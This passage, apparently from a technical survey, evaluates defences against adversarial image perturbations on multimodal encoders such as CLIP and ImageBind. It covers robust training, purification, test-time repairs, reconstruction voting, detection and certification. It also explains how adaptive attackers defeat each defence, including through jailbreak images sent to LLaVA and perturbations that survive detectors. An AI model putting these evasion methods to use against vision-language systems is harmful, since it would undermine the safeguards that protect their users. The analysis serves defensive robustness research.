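A small extra network sets a penalty for each image and raises it where the embedding has drifted too far. A larger drift limit, ρ, makes the model more robust. The team proved that the limit keeps every cosine similarity within 2√ρ of its original value. For ρ = 0.1, one of the values they used, this bound is 0.63, more than twice the similarity of a typical true pair in ImageBind. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use, and the main evidence for LORE is its test results.

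LORE's results are better than FARE's, though they come mostly from a smaller version of CLIP and aren't comparable with the table above. When both methods trained at 4/255, LORE averaged 50.2% on unaltered images and 22.5% on images attacked at 4/255, while FARE averaged 44.7% and 18.2%. The original encoder averaged 64.0% and 0%.

Neither method holds up well beyond the budget it was trained for. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, with another version of CLIP, both trained at 4/255:

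| Method | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 58.1% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| LORE | 71.5% | 62.3% | 53.3% | 34.7% | 9.1% |

Most of the embedding attacks in earlier sections used perturbation limits of 8/255 or 16/255. Robust training forces an attacker to make larger changes, but changes of 16/255 are still faint enough for many uses.

FARE's apparent resistance to jailbreaks is also doubtful. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the output attack by Qi, Huang and colleagues on LLaVA with 40 harmful requests. At 16/255, the number that produced harmful answers rose from 12 to 24 with the original CLIP, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. FARE can hardly classify anything under attack at 8/255, so it is unlikely to resist attacks at 16/255, and this one was probably too weak to reveal its vulnerability. The team call the test preliminary and say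 it might overestimate robustness.

Images built on an ordinary CLIP are less of a threat to a robust encoder. At a budget of 4/255, LLaVA's captioning score on such images was 3.1 with the original encoder and 105.3 with FARE, which is about its score on unaltered photos. But the attackers did not know the encoder had changed, and their budget was a quarter of that used by O-Attack and the other recent attacks on commercial chatbots. The FARE and LORE papers both predate O-Attack, so they do not show whether a robust encoder would stop its images.

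### CLIPure: 91% that became 0%

Purification tries to remove the attack from each input and leaves the encoder unchanged. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the image's embedding. The simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding in ten steps towards that of the text "a photo of a.", which names no object. The idea is that ordinary images lie closer to this text than attacked ones do. A second version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a generative model of CLIP embeddings to estimate how ordinary an embedding is.

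CLIPure-Cos seemed unusually strong, reaching 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten categories) at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255. It needed no training and took 1.14 times as long as plain CLIP. CLIPure-Diff took 28 times as long and reached 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% on ImageNet.

The team has since added a correction to the paper. Each purification step uses its own gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate through that gradient to find how a change in the pixels affects the final embedding. A software setting left at its default prevented this, so the attack received incomplete gradients, and the test that the paper had described as adaptive was not adaptive. Under Square Attack, CLIPure-Cos's accuracy fell to 3.3% on CIFAR-10. Across 13 datasets it averaged 3.6%, the same as CLIP with no defence.

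CLIPure-Diff still averaged about 59% under Square Attack, but fell to 0.1% under BPDA. *TARO* (2026), a paper on another purification method, repeated the evaluation with correct gradients and measured 0.0% for both versions. CLIPure-Diff may therefore slow down an attacker who can only send queries, but it gives no protection against one who can compute gradients through it.

The correction also explains why CLIPure-Cos did no harm to ordinary images. The method moves an embedding along the gradient of a cosine similarity, which is always perpendicular to the embedding, and it takes very large steps, of size 30. Suppose an embedding of length 1 starts 73 degrees from the blank text. The first step swings it by 88 degrees, to 15 degrees past the text. The second swings it back by 83 degrees, to 68 degrees from the text on the original side. After an even number of steps, the embedding is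 roughly where it began. The purification therefore changes so little that images keep the labels they had, including the false labels of attacked images.

In the original results, CLIPure-Diff did better on a collection of car photos at an attack budget of 4/255 than at 2/255. This was a warning sign, because a larger budget can only help an attacker. The team first attributed it to randomness in the method. *TARO* cautions that the episode does not show that all defences of this type are ineffective, only that they need testing with complete gradients.

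### COLA and other repairs at the time of use

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, propose COLA, which tries to bring an attacked image back into line with the text embeddings. It has two parts:

1. COLA collects the embeddings of many descriptions of every category, finds the main directions in which they vary, and discards the part of the image's embedding that lies outside those directions.
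2. It makes several cropped, flipped or resized copies of the image and matches the whole set of copies to the whole set of descriptions for each category. It picks the category with the lowest total cost of matching, a calculation known as optimal transport.

COLA needs no training, though the encoder must embed every copy. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 1.1% to 50.0%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

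The first part of COLA, the projection, cannot do much against a false match by itself. If a caption's embedding lies within the directions that COLA keeps, discarding the rest of the image's embedding does not change the image's dot product with that caption. In the earlier example, the attacked dog photo had similarities of 0.54 to "a dog" and 0.60 to "a bridge". Projecting its embedding onto the space of the three captions and rescaling it gives 0.81 and 0.90, so "a bridge" is still the closer match. COLA keeps only the strongest directions, so some rankings can change, but much of the benefit probably comes from the altered copies. Attacks that ignore cropping and flipping are often fragile under both, as they are under JPEG compression.

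Zhu and colleagues report results for two standard attacks, projected gradient descent and CW, and note that defences applied at the time of use often fail against adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew about COLA could optimise the image over many random crops and flips, and could aim it directly at a caption so that the projection would have nothing to remove.

Several related methods also act at the time of use. One of the best known, the test-time counterattack (TTC), adds its own perturbation to the image. According to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), this pushes the image's embedding away from its current, possibly corrupted position. *ATAC* (2025) argues that moving the embedding away from a false position does not necessarily move it towards the right one. TTC also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 62.1% to 51.7% on ImageNet in the COLA tests.

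*FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that its counterattack raised accuracy at 1/255 by an average of 52 percentage points. The attackers in that test had full access to CLIP but did not know that the user had added a defence. JPEG looked effective under the same condition. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) notes that existing defences of this type remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them.

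Reported results for these methods keep improving. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight of them, and its own method and one called R-TPT keep about 60% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photos, compared with 36% for TTC. On CIFAR-100, however, R-TPT keeps 58% and the new method 29%, so the ranking depends on the dataset. Given the CLIPure case, such figures deserve little confidence unless the attack was optimised through each defence with complete gradients.

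### Voting over reconstructed images

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed specifically against Adversarial Illusions. It passes the image through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The code includes random noise, so each reconstruction is slightly different. The defence makes ten reconstructions, runs each through ImageBind and the downstream task, and takes a majority vote of the results.

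The downstream task was image generation, and a classifier labelled each generated picture. Without the defence, the classifier's top label was the attacker's target for 62% of the pictures and the original subject for none. With the defence, it was the target for none and the original subject for 43%, about the same as the 42% the undefended system achieved on unaltered photos. A single VAE reconstruction recovered the original subject only 22% of the time, so much of the recovery comes from the vote.

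Blocking the attacker's target was easy when the attack was not designed to overcome the defence. JPEG compression, blurring and slight rotation each also cut the target's success rate to 0%. They were worse at recovering the original subject, with rates of 25% to 32%.

The paper reports less than 2% extra computing time, because a VAE reconstruction takes 0.3 seconds and the rest of the system takes 18. This figure leaves out the vote, which requires running each of the ten reconstructions through the encoder and the image generator, so the defended system needs roughly ten times the computation. Voting also requires outputs that can be counted. For written descriptions, which have no label to vote on, extra reconstructions made no significant difference.

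The team tested this defence against an attacker who knew about it by optimising images through the VAE for up to 3,000 steps. They counted an attack as successful if the image reached a similarity of 0.8 to the target. None did, and most stayed below 0.19. Without the VAE, attacks generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. That threshold was strict, since attacks without the defence typically succeeded at about 0.52, but 0.19 is too low by either standard.

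Akbarian and colleagues explain this result by saying that the VAE "disrupts the gradient flow". This is a reason for caution, because it is close to a description of obfuscated gradients, and they did not try BPDA, Square Attack or averaging over the VAE's random noise. The VAE may really remove most effective perturbations, because it can only produce images similar to those it was trained on. However, a better attack might find perturbations that still work, and one experiment with ordinary gradient descent is not enough to show which is true.

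### Detecting an attack by altering the image

A system could also try to recognise attacked images and refuse them. A detector can make several altered copies of an image, for example by flipping or slightly blurring it, and measure how similar their embeddings are to the original's. A flipped photo of a dog still shows a dog, so its embedding should hardly move. The embedding of an attacked image moves much more, because the alteration disturbs the perturbation.

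Sawai and Zhou measured this on ImageBind with six alterations, including compression, blurring, flipping and colour changes. The average similarity was 0.91 for ordinary photos. For attacked photos that had reached a similarity of 0.7 to their target, it was 0.38 with GapAttack and 0.32 with alignment alone. Staying on the image side of the modality gap makes an attacked image slightly more stable, but still far too unstable to pass for an ordinary one.

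Neither attack was designed to evade detection. Zhang, Jha and colleagues had run a similar test that included the photos they built to survive JPEG compression.

| Alteration | Unaltered photos | Original attack | JPEG-resistant attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Colour change | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
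| Horizontal flip | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Perspective change | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The attacker had prepared only for compression, yet the photos became more stable under all six alterations. To survive one kind of damage, a perturbation apparently needs coarser patterns, which also survive other kinds.

The average scores still differ, but individual scores now overlap. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a detector with a threshold of 0.65 would catch about 98% of the original attacks and almost never flag an ordinary photo. Against the JPEG-resistant attack, a threshold of 0.83 would miss about 29% of attacked photos and wrongly flag about 23% of ordinary ones. Few services could tolerate that many false alarms. An attacker who optimised for all six alterations would presumably do even better.

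Detectors that look for embeddings far from those of ordinary images have the same problem, as PTA's success against one showed.

### Could a guarantee replace testing?

Every result so far depends on which attacks researchers tried. Certified robustness would avoid this dependence with a proof that no perturbation within a budget δ can move an embedding by more than some distance γ.

The dog photo's similarity to "a dog" exceeds its similarity to "a cat" by 0.10. If the two captions have a similarity of 0.5, their embeddings are 1 apart, and moving the photo's embedding by γ can change that lead by at most γ. A guarantee for this photo would therefore need γ to be below 0.10. By comparison, the attacked photos in *Breaking the Illusion* had a similarity of only 0.11 to their unaltered versions, which corresponds to a distance of 1.33.

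Zhang, Jha and colleagues see two obstacles to certifying that an encoder is robust. Existing certification methods apply to classifiers with fixed labels, whereas developers use an encoder for tasks that nobody has specified in advance. It is also hard to choose δ, the largest change to an image that the certificate covers. If δ is small, the attacker can exceed it with changes that people still don't notice. If it is large, the encoder has to give nearly the same embedding to images that differ in meaning.

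The team uses two altered images to show that no single limit on pixel changes works for both. The first differs from its original by more than 0.3 of the range of pixel values but still looks like the same thing, while the second differs by less than 0.3 but looks like something else. An encoder that treats everything within 0.3 as equivalent would treat the second image as equivalent to its original, and one with a smaller limit would leave the first image unprotected.

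The argument is strong against a guarantee meant to cover every change that people would overlook, but weaker against one that covers only smaller changes. A change of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly five times the 16/255 limit used in most attacks in this field, and the example does not show that two images within 16/255 of each other often differ in meaning. A certificate at 16/255 could still be useful if someone could build it, because attackers would need larger changes, which people are more likely to notice. Zhang, Jha and colleagues knew of no multi-modal encoder with a certificate of any size.
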